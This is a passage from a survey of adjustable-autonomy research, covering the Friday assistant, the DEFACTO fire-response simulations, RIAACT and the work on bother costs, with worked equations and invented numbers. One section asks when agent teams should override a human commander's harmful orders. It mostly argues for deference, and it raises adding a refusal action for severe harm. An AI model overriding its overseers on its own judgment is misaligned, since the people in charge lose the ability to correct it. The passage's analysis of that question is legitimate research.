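Solvers can also save work when only part of the state is hidden. Friday's meeting MDP was large mainly because of its fine time steps, but an agent always knows the time. If it is unsure only about whether the user is at her desk, its belief at each moment is a single number, p. A problem of Friday's size with a hidden location would probably be manageable today.

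### Where the probabilities come from

All these solvers need someone to supply the observation probabilities. Some mistakes do little harm. If the designer of the agent in the silence example started p at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the agent would wait four steps instead of two, because each silence would correct part of the error.

Mistakes in the estimated chances of a reply can be worse. If the designer assumed that a user who is away has a 0.5 chance of replying in each step, the expected gain from waiting would never fall below 4, and the agent would never take the decision back. The agent can learn from silence only if its model includes a situation in which a reply is unlikely, such as when the user has left their handheld computer at home.

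A designer can use past questions to estimate how likely a user is to reply, if the user's location was recorded each time. Friday's GPS readings and the activity on its users' workstations could supply those locations. The accuracy of progress readings is harder to estimate, because someone has to record each task's actual progress. The assistant could ask users, but it is meant to avoid interrupting them.

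### From models to working assistants

The task problem came from CALO, a large project to build a personal assistant. *An Intelligent Personal Assistant for Task and Time Management* (Myers, Berry and colleagues, 2007) lists adjustable autonomy among the technologies in the assistant built for CALO. The project also deployed a calendar agent called PTIME. *Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent* (2006) describes the practical problems, including constraint reasoning, unobtrusive learning, and fitting into a user's normal work.

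*Demonstration of Teamwork in Uncertain Domains using Hybrid BDI-POMDP Systems*, by Gupta, Varakantham and colleagues, describes a working demonstration of the POMDP at a 2007 conference. Three users, Karen, Ray and Ken, had to hire a new employee, a job the researchers divided into nine small tasks. Whenever an agent received a task, the software computed a policy for when to wait, ask the user or reallocate the task. A separate program tracked progress and supplied the observations.

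The demonstration showed that software could compute these policies and use them to coordinate several agents. But the hiring scenario was simplified, and a demonstration can't show whether people would rely on the agents for months, as Friday's users did.

Slightly more evidence comes from outside the office. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005) describes MDP and POMDP models that guide a person through washing their hands. Professional caregivers judged the resulting policies useful. This setting is easier in one respect, since no team is waiting for the person to finish.

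## Human involvement in simulated disaster response

Friday asked its user about her own plans, but an incident commander, the officer in charge at a fire, has to decide for many engines at once while the fires spread. Nathan Schurr, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, worked with Tambe, Scerri and others on DEFACTO, a simulation of the commander's job. They used it to study how many of these decisions a team of agents should leave to the commander. In a small experiment, they found that involving a person sometimes made the team perform worse.

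### A city with spreading fires

Before the DEFACTO training system, the Los Angeles Fire Department trained its commanders with simulated disasters acted out by firefighters. *The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) describes sessions in which the trainee sat at a desk near a projected picture of the disaster, while firefighters at the back of the room played the crews over the radio. According to USC Viterbi's *Computer Science Thesis Helps Train Firefighters* (2007), these exercises occupied dozens of senior staff for hours, and so many trainees shared each one that nobody got much practice. DEFACTO used agents in place of the firefighters who acted out the disaster.

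In the scenario, a missile hits an airliner that is about to land in Los Angeles, and the crash starts fires in several places. The fires spread to neighbouring buildings unless engines contain them quickly. Each agent controls one fire engine, and the team tries to save as many buildings as possible. The researchers modelled a crowded block in Kobe and a more open university campus.

The commander assigns engines to fires using a flat map of the city with a list of the tasks that agents have handed to her. She can also move through the streets in a three-dimensional model and see a fire from an engine's position. The researchers generated the model of the campus from laser scans in two days.

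The agents can also assign engines without her. Each engine has a proxy, a program that divides up tasks with the other engines' proxies by passing tokens. Each token represents one task and carries a threshold, the minimum capability an engine needs to take the task. A proxy keeps a token if its engine meets the threshold and otherwise passes it on. If the tokens it holds add up to more work than its engine can do, the proxy keeps the ones that make the best use of the engine and passes on the rest.

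### From one agent's decision to a team's

In the strategies described so far, one agent held a decision or gave it to somebody else. Schurr and his colleagues added strategies in which the whole team holds the decision, and denoted this by A_T. They compared four strategies.

| Strategy | Who assigns engines to fires |
|---|---|
| A_T | The agents, through their tokens, with no human involvement |
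| H | The commander, from the start |
| AH | An agent tries first, and gives the commander any task it can't perform immediately |
| A_T H | Each task goes round all the agents first, and reaches the commander only if none of them can take it |

A_T H should burden the commander less than AH, because a free fire engine elsewhere in the city can take a task before it reaches her.

Three of these strategies end with H, whereas nearly all the strategies that Scerri and colleagues recommended for Friday ended with the agent making the decision. Schurr and colleagues mentioned that a strategy could return control from a person to the team, but they did not test one that did. If the commander was too busy to deal with a fire on her list, the strategies ending with H had no later step in which the agents took back control of it.

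### The model for a team

Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, in *The Future of Disaster Response*, also from 2005, extended the expected-utility equations to many agents working on many tasks at once. They assumed that all the agents are alike and that each completes one task per time step. Write n for the number of engines, J for the number of tasks, q for the quality of an agent's decision and T for the last step. Every unfinished task costs the team 1 per step. The value of leaving everything to the agents is then

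EU(A_T) = Σ from t = 1 to T of [ n·q − (J − n·t) ]

The first term is the value of the tasks completed in step t, and the bracketed one is the number still unfinished.

A commander differs from the agents in three ways. Her decisions are better, with quality q_H. She can direct only m engines effectively, where m rises with n but stays below both n and a personal limit, B. She also needs time to start, so she gives her first orders in step h. Until then, all J tasks remain unfinished:

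EU(H) = Σ from t = h to T of [ m·q_H − (J − m·(t − h)) ] − J·(h − 1)

Under A_T H, the agents work during the steps that she would otherwise waste:

EU(A_T H) = Σ from t = 1 to h − 1 of [ n·q − (J − n·t) ] + Σ from t = h to T of [ m·q_H − (J − n − m·(t − h)) ]

The last expression assumes that the agents have completed n tasks when the commander takes over, which is correct only if h is 2. It also simplifies the strategy by passing the whole operation to her in step h, so that only m engines work from then on. In the simulation, she received only the tasks that the agents could not take.

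In this invented example, there are 50 tasks and five steps. An agent's decision is worth 2, the commander's is worth 8, and she starts in step 2. Doing nothing would lose 250. The table shows each strategy's gain over doing nothing.

| Engines | Engines she directs effectively | A_T | H | A_T H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 100 | 114 | 142 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 150 | 133 | 175 |
| 10 | 4 | 250 | 152 | 222 |

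With four engines, both strategies that use the commander are better than A_T. With six engines, she helps only if the agents work first. With ten, her better decisions don't make up for the six engines she can't direct, and the agents do best alone.

Schurr and colleagues plotted the equations for four kinds of commander, combining high or low decision quality with a high or low limit B. The value of the commander's strategies rose more steeply in small teams when her decisions were better, and kept rising in larger teams when her limit was higher. Eventually this value levelled off and the value of A_T overtook it.

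In these equations, an extra engine may add very little under H or A_T H, but it never reduces the value of either strategy, because q_H is constant and m never falls. The model also assumes that each task is a separate job for one engine and that the number of tasks never grows, whereas real fires spread and several engines put one out faster. The equations work only while tasks remain, because after a team finishes all 50, they would count tasks that don't exist.

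### Three volunteers and 81 runs

The researchers tested the strategies with three volunteers, who each worked with teams of 4, 6 and 10 engines. Each volunteer used H, AH and A_T H three times with each team size, for a total of 27 runs of 15 minutes each. Including two hours of practice, this took about nine hours per person. Every run began with the same fires and the same damage. The researchers averaged the number of buildings saved over three runs and compared it with the number saved by the agents working alone.

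| Engines | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | The agents alone saved 50 buildings. The strategies that involved a person did better, and A_T H beat H for all three volunteers. |
| 6 | The agents alone saved more than with four engines. Volunteers 2 and 3 saved fewer than with four when they used AH or A_T H. |
| 10 | Teams that included a person recovered from the fall at six engines, but for volunteers 1 and 3 the agents alone beat every other strategy. |

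The results for four and ten engines roughly fit the model, in which a person helps a small team but a large enough team does better alone. A 2003 paper by an overlapping group had concluded that human involvement always helped, but Schurr and colleagues called that conclusion preliminary.

The fall at six engines doesn't fit the model, in which the benefit of more engines can shrink but not become a loss. The recovery at ten engines is just as hard to explain with a limit on attention, which ought to matter more as the team grows. AH also sometimes beat A_T H, although A_T H was designed to make better use of the person's time. The researchers had not written an equation for AH.

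### Why six engines did worse than four

*The Future of Disaster Response* did not explain the fall. In their April 2005 report, Schurr and colleagues looked for the cause in the volunteers' orders. The table lists the number of orders with 4, 6 and 10 engines.

| Volunteer | H | AH | A_T H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91, 92, 154 | 118, 128, 132 | 104, 83, 64 |
| 2 | 138, 129, 180 | 146, 144, 72 | 109, 120, 38 |
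| 3 | 117, 132, 152 | 133, 136, 97 | 116, 58, 57 |

The researchers first estimated how many engines each volunteer was effectively using, by dividing the volunteer's orders by the number of assignments per engine when the agents worked alone. If the agents made 30 assignments per engine and a volunteer gave 120 orders, the volunteer was using four engines' worth of capacity. The volunteers used about as much capacity with six engines as with four. Under H, for example, they gave an average of 115 orders with four engines and 118 with six. This is the limited attention that the model assumed, and it explains why two more engines helped so little, but not why the teams saved fewer buildings.

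The researchers next considered whether the volunteers had given fewer orders, and decided that they had not. Their figures support this in three of the four cases where performance fell. In the fourth, volunteer 3 under A_T H, orders halved from 116 to 58, so fewer orders may partly explain the drop.

The remaining possibility was that the orders were worse. In this simulation, more engines are likely to put out a fire sooner, so the researchers measured the quality of orders by the number of engines per fire. Under AH and A_T H, teams of six sent markedly fewer engines to each fire than teams of four. A fire that gets too few engines has more time to spread, and each building it reaches adds to the commander's work. The model was therefore wrong to treat q_H as constant, because the quality of the volunteers' decisions depended on team size.

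Schurr and colleagues did not explain why people with more engines would send fewer to each fire. They reported the drop for the two strategies in which agents and a person both assigned engines, so the person and the agents may have interfered with each other. If the agents send two engines to one fire and the commander sends the next two somewhere else, neither fire may get enough. When the agents worked alone, a single procedure assigned every engine, and adding engines always helped. An order from the commander replaced part of that procedure's plan, and the strategies gave the agents no way to question the order.

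Schurr gave a related explanation in 2007. USC Viterbi reported his finding that people did better than small teams of agents but barely better than large ones, because disagreements between the person and the agents ended in a compromise plan. "Even wrong decisions can lead to better results", he said, presumably meaning that a mediocre plan that every engine follows can beat a mixture of two better ones. This account is more favorable to the human commanders than the 2005 results, in which the largest teams of agents did better alone than with two of the three volunteers.

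### How much three volunteers can show

The differences between volunteers are as large as some of the effects. With ten engines, the agents alone were the best choice for two volunteers but not for the third. The researchers reported no significance tests, and each average comes from three runs, so a single bad run could have produced part of the fall at six engines. However, the fall occurred for two volunteers and under two strategies, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation. *The DEFACTO System for Human Omnipresence to Coordinate Agent Teams* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005), a two-page summary, reports the same three volunteers, so it adds no independent evidence.

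Practice may also have affected the results. Each volunteer faced the same starting fires 27 times and could have learned where they would spread. The researchers did not report the order of the runs, so a strategy tested later might have benefited. They also did not report whether any volunteers had fought fires or commanded engines.

The measure also favoured the agents because it counted every building equally, so a commander who held back engines to protect a hospital would have scored badly. Schurr and colleagues had argued for involving people partly because some decisions are moral or political, and because people know things the agents don't. The experiment gave people little chance to use that judgement or knowledge. It is good evidence that a person can disrupt software that already performs its task well, but weak evidence about who should command a real response.

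The researchers suggested choosing a strategy for a commander by having her direct a small team, say four engines, and comparing the result with what the agents achieve alone to estimate her decision quality. The better her decisions, the larger the team in which she should stay involved. But volunteers 2 and 3 made worse decisions with six engines than with four, so a test with four would have overestimated their decision quality with six. A trainer would do better to test a commander at the team size she will lead.

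Every run also used one fixed strategy throughout. The researchers wrote that flexible strategies would ease the problems they had found, and their results suggest that different people and team sizes need different strategies. But they did not test a team that chose its own strategy.

### What the commander could see

In the experiment on strategies, the volunteers used only the flat map. The researchers left out the three-dimensional view, which was meant to show what each engine faced, so that differences in people's ability to navigate it would not affect the results.

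A separate test with 20 people who knew the university campus suggests that the choice of view mattered. They took an average of 29.3 seconds to find a particular building on the flat map and 17.1 seconds in the three-dimensional view. In a second task, they assigned engines to two burning buildings shown on the map, then saw the same scene in three dimensions, after which 90% changed their assignments.

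Some of the harm in the first experiment may have come from the display, because a commander who would send engines elsewhere after a better look is making decisions on poor information. However, the test did not measure whether the new assignments would have saved more buildings. Everybody saw the map first, and some people might have changed their minds after a second look at the same map. The researchers did not repeat the first experiment with both views available, which would have separated the effect of the display from the effect of the person.

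Schurr, Patil and colleagues (2006) later changed DEFACTO's visual display, difficulty levels and scale in response to feedback from the fire department. They ran initial training exercises to show that the system gave trainees useful feedback. DEFACTO can succeed as a training tool regardless of which strategy performs best, because a trainee can learn from a run in which the agents would have done better alone.

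### People in the field

In later work, software planned tasks for people in the field. In AtomicOrchid, a game that combines a simulated disaster with real movement, players carry out rescue tasks and communicate with each other and with a headquarters through a mobile phone application. A planning agent sends them their tasks as messages. Ramchurn, Jiang and colleagues found that people completed more tasks, and more efficiently, when they could ask the agent for plans than when they divided up the tasks among themselves. The researchers also warned that this flexibility could lead to poor performance if left unchecked.

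Ramchurn and colleagues added a software planner to a team of people and the team improved, whereas Schurr and colleagues added a person to a team that already had a software planner and the team sometimes got worse. Both results would make sense if software is better than a person at tracking which team members are free and matching them to tasks.

Response speed probably matters as well. In the AtomicOrchid trials, flexibility helped most when the agent responded quickly to players' requests. In DEFACTO, the agents waited for the person, who had to handle every task on the list while the fires spread.

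## When the human and the agents disagree and time is short

When a DEFACTO commander sent an engine to a fire, her order took effect at once, and the agents could not question it. Friday's strategies also ended as soon as somebody made a decision. In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) objected that this kind of planning treats human decisions as infallible.

That was reasonable for an office assistant, whose user knew her own plans. A commander sees the whole city, but it may be impossible to keep her accurately informed about what each engine faces, and her orders sometimes made the DEFACTO team do worse. Schurr and colleagues concluded that agents cannot blindly accept or reject every order. Sometimes they should object first, although the fires spread while they do.

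RIAACT stands for Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time. The researchers published a fuller version in 2009, *Improving Adjustable Autonomy Strategies for Time-Critical Domains*, which took up three challenges:

- People and agents can reach inconsistent decisions, and settling the difference takes an unpredictable amount of time.
- Deadlines call for precise timing, but earlier planners divided time into fixed steps.
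- A person or agent may need to break off an action that is taking too long.

The 2008 version did not allow for interruption. Its third challenge was the complexity of coordinating a whole team's dealings with one person.

### Who decided, and does anyone object?

RIAACT represents one team decision, such as how to divide six engines among several fires, with seven states.

| State | Situation | Possible actions |
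|---|---|---|
| Aa | The agents have control | Decide, or transfer control to the human |
| Ha | The human has control | Decide, or transfer control to the agents |
| Adi | The agents have decided and the human disagrees | Resolve, or execute the decision anyway |
| Adc | The agents have decided and the human agrees | Execute |
| Hdi | The human has decided and the agents expect a substantial loss to the team | Resolve, or execute the decision anyway |
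| Hdc | The human has decided and the agents don't object | Execute |
| Finish | The team has carried out the decision | None |

The letters i and c stand for "inconsistent" and "consistent". A human decision counts as consistent if the agents expect it to help, or if they have too little information to object.

The resolve action moves a decision from an inconsistent state to the matching consistent one, which has a higher reward. Schurr and colleagues did not specify how the human and the agents settle their disagreement. An agent might, for example, show the commander a burning building she had overlooked, but RIAACT needs only an estimate of how long the resolution will take. Every action has its own probability distribution over durations, and the team receives the reward only if it reaches Finish before the deadline.

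Once one agent has computed the policy, it sends the policy to the others, and they all treat it as a joint plan. If any agent notices an inconsistency, the whole team commits to resolving it, so the commander doesn't receive the same objection from six engines. An agent that learns the inconsistency has been resolved, or can't be, tells the rest. The team therefore avoids the much harder calculation in which every agent plans for what every other agent might do.

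### Resolve, execute or break off

Suppose a commander has given an order that the agents doubt. Carrying it out would save 7.5 buildings, while an order that both sides accept would save 10. Carrying out an order takes two seconds. A discussion takes four seconds with probability 0.5, eight seconds with probability 0.3, and 16 seconds with probability 0.2. The durations are invented, but the rewards are those the researchers used in 2009. The table gives the expected number of buildings saved.

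| Time left | Execute the order now | Discuss to the end | Discuss, but break off in time to execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 seconds | 7.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 7 seconds | 7.5 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 5 seconds | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

With 20 seconds left, even the longest discussion can end in time. With 12 seconds, an agent that has to finish what it starts should still discuss the order, but it runs a 20% risk of saving nothing. With seven seconds, it should execute the doubtful order, because a discussion has only a 50% chance of ending in time.

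An agent loses much less by starting a discussion if it can break it off. With seven seconds left, it can talk for up to five seconds and still carry out the original order, so a discussion is worth trying. With five seconds left, even the shortest discussion would end too late, and the agent should carry out the order immediately.

The agent can also learn from how long the discussion has lasted. If a discussion began with 12 seconds left and has reached no agreement after eight, it must be one of the 16-second discussions. It can't finish in time, so the agent should end it at once.

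This inference depends on how the time a resolution takes is distributed. Schurr and colleagues mostly used normal distributions, under which a discussion becomes more likely to end in the next second the longer it has lasted. Only the approaching deadline then gives the agent a reason to stop. Real arguments may behave more like the example, in which a long disagreement suggests that agreement is still far off.

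### Planning without time steps

RIAACT is a time-dependent Markov decision process (TMDP), a kind of model that Justin Boyan and Michael Littman introduced in 2000. An ordinary MDP that depends on time needs a separate state for each moment. A TMDP has one state for each situation, such as Hdi, and gives it a curve that shows its value at every moment up to the deadline. If Δ is the deadline, the value of state s at time t is

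V(s, t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · ∫ from 0 to Δ − t of d(u) · [ R(s, a, s′, t + u) + V(s′, t + u) ] du

Here d(u) is the probability density for the action taking time u to lead from s to s′. The integral averages over the times when the action could end before the deadline, and an action that ends later contributes nothing.

The solver works backwards from Finish. In Hdc the only action is to execute, which took an exponentially distributed time averaging half a second in the researchers' settings. With one second left, there is an 86% chance of finishing in time, so Hdc is worth 8.6. With two seconds left, it is worth 9.8.

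Hdi has one curve for executing the order and another for resolving the inconsistency. The solver calculates the second from the Hdc curve and the distribution of resolution times. The policy follows whichever curve is higher, so the agents stop raising objections when the two curves cross. The solver then calculates the value of Ha from the Hdi and Hdc curves, weighted by how often the agents object.

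The hard part is calculating the integrals for every moment. Schurr and colleagues used the Continuous Phase solver, which Marecki, Sven Koenig and Tambe published in 2007 and which they described as the fastest available. It replaces each duration with a chain of short, exponentially distributed phases, which make the integrals much easier to calculate. For instance, nine phases averaging a third of a second each have a total mean of three seconds and a standard deviation of one second, the same as the normal distribution that the researchers used for a human decision.

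Coarse time steps can make a planner allow too little or too much discussion. Suppose the planner in the example above uses five-second steps. If it rounds durations up, it will calculate that even the shortest discussion and the execution take ten seconds together instead of six, so with seven seconds left it will skip a discussion there is time for. If it rounds to the nearest step, it will treat the two-second execution as instantaneous and may prolong the discussion until there is no time left to carry out any order.

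Finer steps avoid this but multiply the states. Schurr and colleagues wrote that this "state space explosion" slows MDPs and POMDPs too much for urgent decisions. The objection is weaker for their own model, which has seven states and a 20-second horizon. Steps of a tenth of a second would give it 1,400 states, half as many as Friday's meeting MDP. Their 2008 paper included no running times or comparison with a planner that used fine steps.

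An ordinary TMDP also commits the agent to each action until that action ends. The 2009 paper introduced the interruptible-action TMDP, which lets an agent stop an action at any moment in continuous time.

### What the experiments found

In 2008, Schurr and colleagues first computed a policy for a simple test problem with six agents. The human and the agents each had a 0.5 chance of making a decision that the other side accepted. The reward for the agents' decision was 6 if the human accepted it and 5 if not. A human decision took three seconds on average, an agent's took half a second, and resolving an inconsistency took nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five.

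The best policy depended on the time left. The agents should give the decision to the human if more than 3.9 seconds remained. A human in control should try to decide if more than 3.6 seconds remained, and otherwise hand the decision back to the agents, who would decide faster but less well. If the agents had decided and the human disagreed, they should try to resolve the disagreement only if at least 14.8 seconds remained. Resolving it raises the reward from 5 to 6, so it is worth trying only if the chance of succeeding in time is at least five in six. A rough calculation by hand puts that threshold at about 14.4 seconds.

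One of the rewards printed in the 2008 paper must be wrong. The paper gives 7.5 for a human decision that the agents object to and 6 for one that they accept, which would leave the agents no reason to object. In 2009 the researchers gave 10 for the accepted decision, which fits the 2008 policy better. A hand calculation puts the time for the human to hand back control at about 3.8 seconds before the deadline with a reward of 10 and 4.4 seconds with a reward of 6. The published time is 3.6 seconds.

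The second experiment used the DEFACTO simulator, with six fire-engine agents and a simulated commander. The commander had made a decision that the agents objected to, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires would spread out of control. The researchers assumed that the objection was useful half the time. They compared RIAACT with always accepting and always rejecting the commander's decision, averaging the results over 50 runs for each of five distributions of resolution time.

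RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed rule, and its advantage shrank as resolutions took longer. The smallest difference, when resolutions took a mean of 12 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, was still statistically significant (p = 0.016).

That last result is puzzling, because such a resolution has only about a 5% chance of ending within 8.7 seconds. The table uses the 2009 rewards and leaves out the time needed to execute the order. Always accepting the commander's decision would be worth 7.5 in every row.

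| Resolution time (mean, standard deviation) | Chance of ending in time | Value of resolving with no way back | Value of resolving with the order as a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | nearly 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 6, 4 | 75% | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| 9, 5 | 48% | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| 12, 6 | 29% | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 12, 2 | 5% | 0.5 | 7.6 |

Without a fallback, the agents should resolve the inconsistency in the first row and execute the order in the last three, where RIAACT would do exactly as well as always accepting. In the second row, the two choices tie until execution time is counted, which favours executing. The last column matches the pattern the researchers reported, in which the gain shrinks but never disappears. The simulated team may therefore have been able to fall back on the commander's order when time ran out, although the 2008 model had no such action. The simulator's rewards may also have differed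 from those in the test problem.

A simulated commander let the researchers repeat the runs often enough for statistical tests, which the earlier study with three volunteers had lacked. But she never argued with the agents, because the experiment modeled resolving a disagreement as a random delay. The results therefore support the timing of the policy, but they don't show whether agents can persuade a real commander or how she would react to software that questions her orders.

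### Orders that would harm the team

At a 2006 workshop, two years before RIAACT, members of the group had asked when agents should follow a harmful order. *Asimovian Multiagents* (Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues, 2007) applied Asimov's first two laws of robotics to teams of people and agents. The First Law forbids a robot to harm people, and the Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First.

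The researchers identified three difficulties in applying Asimov's laws. Asimov wrote about one robot and one person, but these agents work in teams. "Harm" is abstract, so designers have to define it concretely for each system. Agents and people both have imperfect information, so they have to apply the laws while uncertain. The researchers concentrated on the last difficulty, arguing that agents must detect this uncertainty and overcome it while obeying the laws.

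In the disaster simulation, if harm includes any avoidable loss of a building, Asimov's First Law would let the agents refuse every order they thought was less than the best, and the commander would have no real authority. If harm means only injury to people, the agents would have to carry out an order that wasted half the fire engines. Under either definition, the agents have to estimate the consequences of an order, and the law does not specify how sure they must be.

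Weld and Etzioni asked a similar question in 1994, about when an agent should prevent a person from harming herself. Their planner assumed complete knowledge, which a fire-engine agent lacks.

RIAACT makes agents more deferential to humans than Asimov's Second Law does. After the human has decided, the agents can object or carry out the decision, but they cannot replace it with their own. If there is too little time for a discussion, they carry out the decision even if they expect it to harm the team.

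There is a good case for this, because the agents may be the ones who are wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of a commander's 100 orders are bad, and the agents object to 8 of the bad orders and 9 of the 90 good ones. They have judged 89 of the 100 orders correctly, but only 8 of their 17 objections, or 47%, are right.

Suppose also that a bad order saves 5 buildings and the agents' alternative would save 8, while a good order saves 9 and the alternative would save only 4. When the agents object, obeying the commander anyway saves 7.1 buildings on average and overriding her saves 5.9. If a discussion shows who is right, the average rises to 8.5. So the agents should discuss the order if there is time and otherwise obey it. Overriding the commander would save more buildings than obeying her only if more than 62.5% of the agents' objections were right.

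The agents' errors are also unlikely to be random. They object when an order makes no sense given what they know, and that is often when the commander knows something they don't, as when she holds engines back to protect a hospital. In Gorder's *Want responsible robotics?*, David Woods, who helped write an alternative to Asimov's laws, gives the similar example of a robot that shouldn't drive off a ledge unless a human needs it to. *Beyond Asimov* likewise proposes laws based on what people and robots can realistically do together, with each accountable to the other.

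Another reason to defer is that the commander needs to know the engines will go where she sends them. If agents override her whenever their calculations disagree with hers, she can't correct them when those calculations are wrong.

The argument for following the human's order weakens as the possible harm grows. If a bad order would trap a crew, and the designers count that as a loss of 100 buildings, overriding is better once more than about 4% of the agents' objections are right. The agents would then override many good orders to prevent a few disasters. RIAACT can represent the severity of such an order by splitting Hdi into several states with different rewards, but its agents would still execute the order if the discussion ran out of time. A designer who wanted them to refuse would have to add a refusal action or a prohibition like the ones Friday's users could set.

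## Learning the human's behaviour from data

RIAACT's agents needed to know how often a commander's orders were wrong and how long an argument with her would take. The designers supplied both numbers by hand, as Friday's designers had done with reply times. Hand-set numbers are one of four simplifications that Scerri and colleagues left in their 2002 theory:

- The agent knows how quickly people reply and how good their decisions are. Its policy is the best one only if these figures are right.
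- A user who replies to Friday is right. If she asks for a 15-minute postponement, the model has her arriving on time for the new start.
- The agent has one decision to hand over, and nothing else competes for the person's attention.
- Other agents' plans for handing over decisions and taking them back make no difference.

RIAACT dropped the 2002 model's assumption that people are always right. Other researchers dropped its remaining assumptions, usually one or two at a time, but often did not keep its treatment of time.

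### Ten questions at once

Suppose a user at her desk takes five minutes on average to answer a question. An agent that asks her one has a 63% chance of a reply within five minutes. If ten agents ask her at the same moment, and she still answers one question every five minutes on average, in no particular order, each agent has only a 10% chance of a reply in the first five minutes. The average wait rises from 5 minutes to 27.5.

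Each agent chose its strategy as if no other agent would ask the human for a decision. If they all follow H(5)A, the agents will make about nine of the ten decisions themselves. Suppose the human's decision is worth 10 and an agent's is worth 2, ignoring the penalty for waiting. Each agent then expects asking the human to be worth 7.1, but the agents will get an average of 2.8.

The agents do even worse if some questions matter more than others. Suppose her answer would improve one decision by 8 and each of the other nine by 1. If all ten agents ask, the expected improvement within five minutes is 0.1 × 8 + 9 × 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. If only the agent with the important decision asks, it is 0.63 × 8 = 5.1. The other nine would help the team most by deciding for themselves, but none of them can tell that from its own MDP. In the 2004 design by Scerri and colleagues, where a few operators served many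 aircraft, such overload would be normal.

Cheng, Micacchi and Cohen, in *Adjusting the Autonomy of Collections of Agents in Multiagent Systems*, proposed a central agent to coordinate these choices. Because this agent sees all ten questions, it can send only the important one. A lighter arrangement gives each user a proxy that counts the requests she has received from everybody. Agents check with the proxy before they ask her, so they know more accurately how busy she is, but they also send more messages.

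Agents' plans can interact even when the agents ask different people. Scerri and colleagues pointed out that an agent about to take back a decision might do better to keep waiting if it knew that another agent was going to wait anyway. If two people are missing from a meeting and one person's Friday agent plans to wait ten minutes, the other's agent gains little by deciding after five.

### The price of bothering someone

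The strategy equations had no penalty for asking a question, and the meeting MDP's penalty depended only on the device Friday used. Neither accounts for the tenth question of a morning being more annoying than the first. Robin Cohen's group at the University of Waterloo worked on this problem in the 2000s. Michael Cheng, a member of the group, started from Scerri and colleagues' strategies and added a bother cost that varies from person to person.

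Jung (2010) explains in *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users* that the bother cost depends on a person's general willingness to help and how busy she is. It also rises with how much she has already been bothered, at different rates for willing and unwilling people.

For example, asking the one-hour user raised the expected value from 1.9 to 3.8, a gain of 1.9. If she is willing to help, the penalty for a question might be 0.5 plus 0.1 for each recent interruption, and the agent should ask if there have been fewer than 14. If she is unwilling, the penalty might be 1 plus 0.5 for each interruption, and the agent should ask only if there has been at most one.

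Cheng also allowed an agent to ask for information without giving up the decision. *Integrating Information Gathering Interaction into Transfer of Control Strategies* (Cheng and Cohen, 2006) makes such questions part of the strategies. Jung calls handing over the decision a full transfer of control and asking for information a partial transfer. Scerri and colleagues had suggested something similar as future work.

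In one of Jung's examples, an agent has to choose a fire engine's route after an earthquake. The direct route crosses a bridge that may have collapsed, and the other route avoids it. Jung gave no travel times, so suppose the direct route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is standing and 40 if the engine has to turn back, while the indirect route takes 20. With a 60% chance that the bridge is standing, the direct route averages 22 minutes, so the agent should choose the indirect one. If somebody near the bridge can tell the agent whether it is standing, the average falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 minutes. Waiting for that answer is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than six minutes.

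Partial transfers let an agent use people who could not make the whole decision. The person at the bridge, for example, doesn't need to know about the other roads. The strategies become more complicated because an answer no longer ends them, so the agent needs a separate continuation for each possible answer. A later version of the model also treated a full transfer as a question, "Can you take over the decision making?" If the person says no, the agent can move on instead of waiting for a response that doesn't come.

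Jung applied the model to emergency rooms, where an agent looks for an expert to help with a patient. The agent also considers how critical the case is and how much each expert knows about it. It periodically refreshes its estimates and chooses a new strategy, which Jung calls strategy regeneration. This helps when an expert becomes busy, but the agent reacts to changes only after they happen, whereas Friday's MDP could plan for the chance that a user would return to her desk.

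Jung tested the approach with worked examples and simulations. Cohen, Jung and colleagues also presented it for hospital decisions in *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*. Jung's agents took their reply probabilities from tables of values for each level of unwillingness, and Jung left learning techniques to future work. The model describes people better than the 2002 theory does, but a designer still has to supply these values.

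### Reply times from past records

An agent can estimate reply times from a record of its past questions, but an agent with a time limit sees only the replies that come before the limit. The one-hour user's agent, for example, takes the decision back after 26 minutes. She answers 35% of its questions in that time, after 12 minutes on average. If the agent averages only these replies, it will estimate her average reply time as 12 minutes instead of 60 and extend its limit to 42 minutes. The value of asking her then falls from 3.8 to 2.1, barely better than the 1.9 for deciding immediately.

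The agent can correct this by dividing its total waiting time, including waits that ended without a reply, by the number of replies. It waits 21 minutes per question on average and gets 0.35 replies per question, so the corrected estimate is 21 / 0.35 = 60 minutes.

An agent that has stopped asking someone questions gets no new data about her, so if it wrongly concludes that she is too slow to be worth asking, nothing will correct the mistake. It could occasionally ask her a question just to learn from the reply, but the expected improvement in its later decisions has to justify interrupting her again.

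An average also hides patterns that an agent could use. Suppose the user is in a seminar for the next 30 minutes and can't reply, but will then be at her desk, where she replies in five minutes on average. Her overall average on such days might be an hour. With the same wait cost as in the worked example, an agent that relies on this average will give up after 26 minutes, four minutes before she returns. By then the decision is worth only 0.7. An agent that can forecast her return should wait for her, which is worth 6.1.

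Horvitz's group at Microsoft worked on predicting when a person will next be present and available. In *Bayesphone*, Horvitz, Koch and colleagues (2005) noted that a mobile phone might be too weak to reason with a probabilistic model of its user, so they did the learning and reasoning in advance on another computer and stored the best actions for future situations on the phone.

### Handing over a car

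Friday could keep people in a meeting room waiting for an extra minute, but a car that can't steer past a certain point has to hand over control before it gets there. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) defines a class of systems in which exactly one of a person and an agent is in control at a time. It sets out the conditions under which whoever has control can always act competently.

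Their model for cars has two levels. The upper level plans the route. The lower level carries out each handover, and is a POMDP because the car can't directly observe whether the driver is ready.

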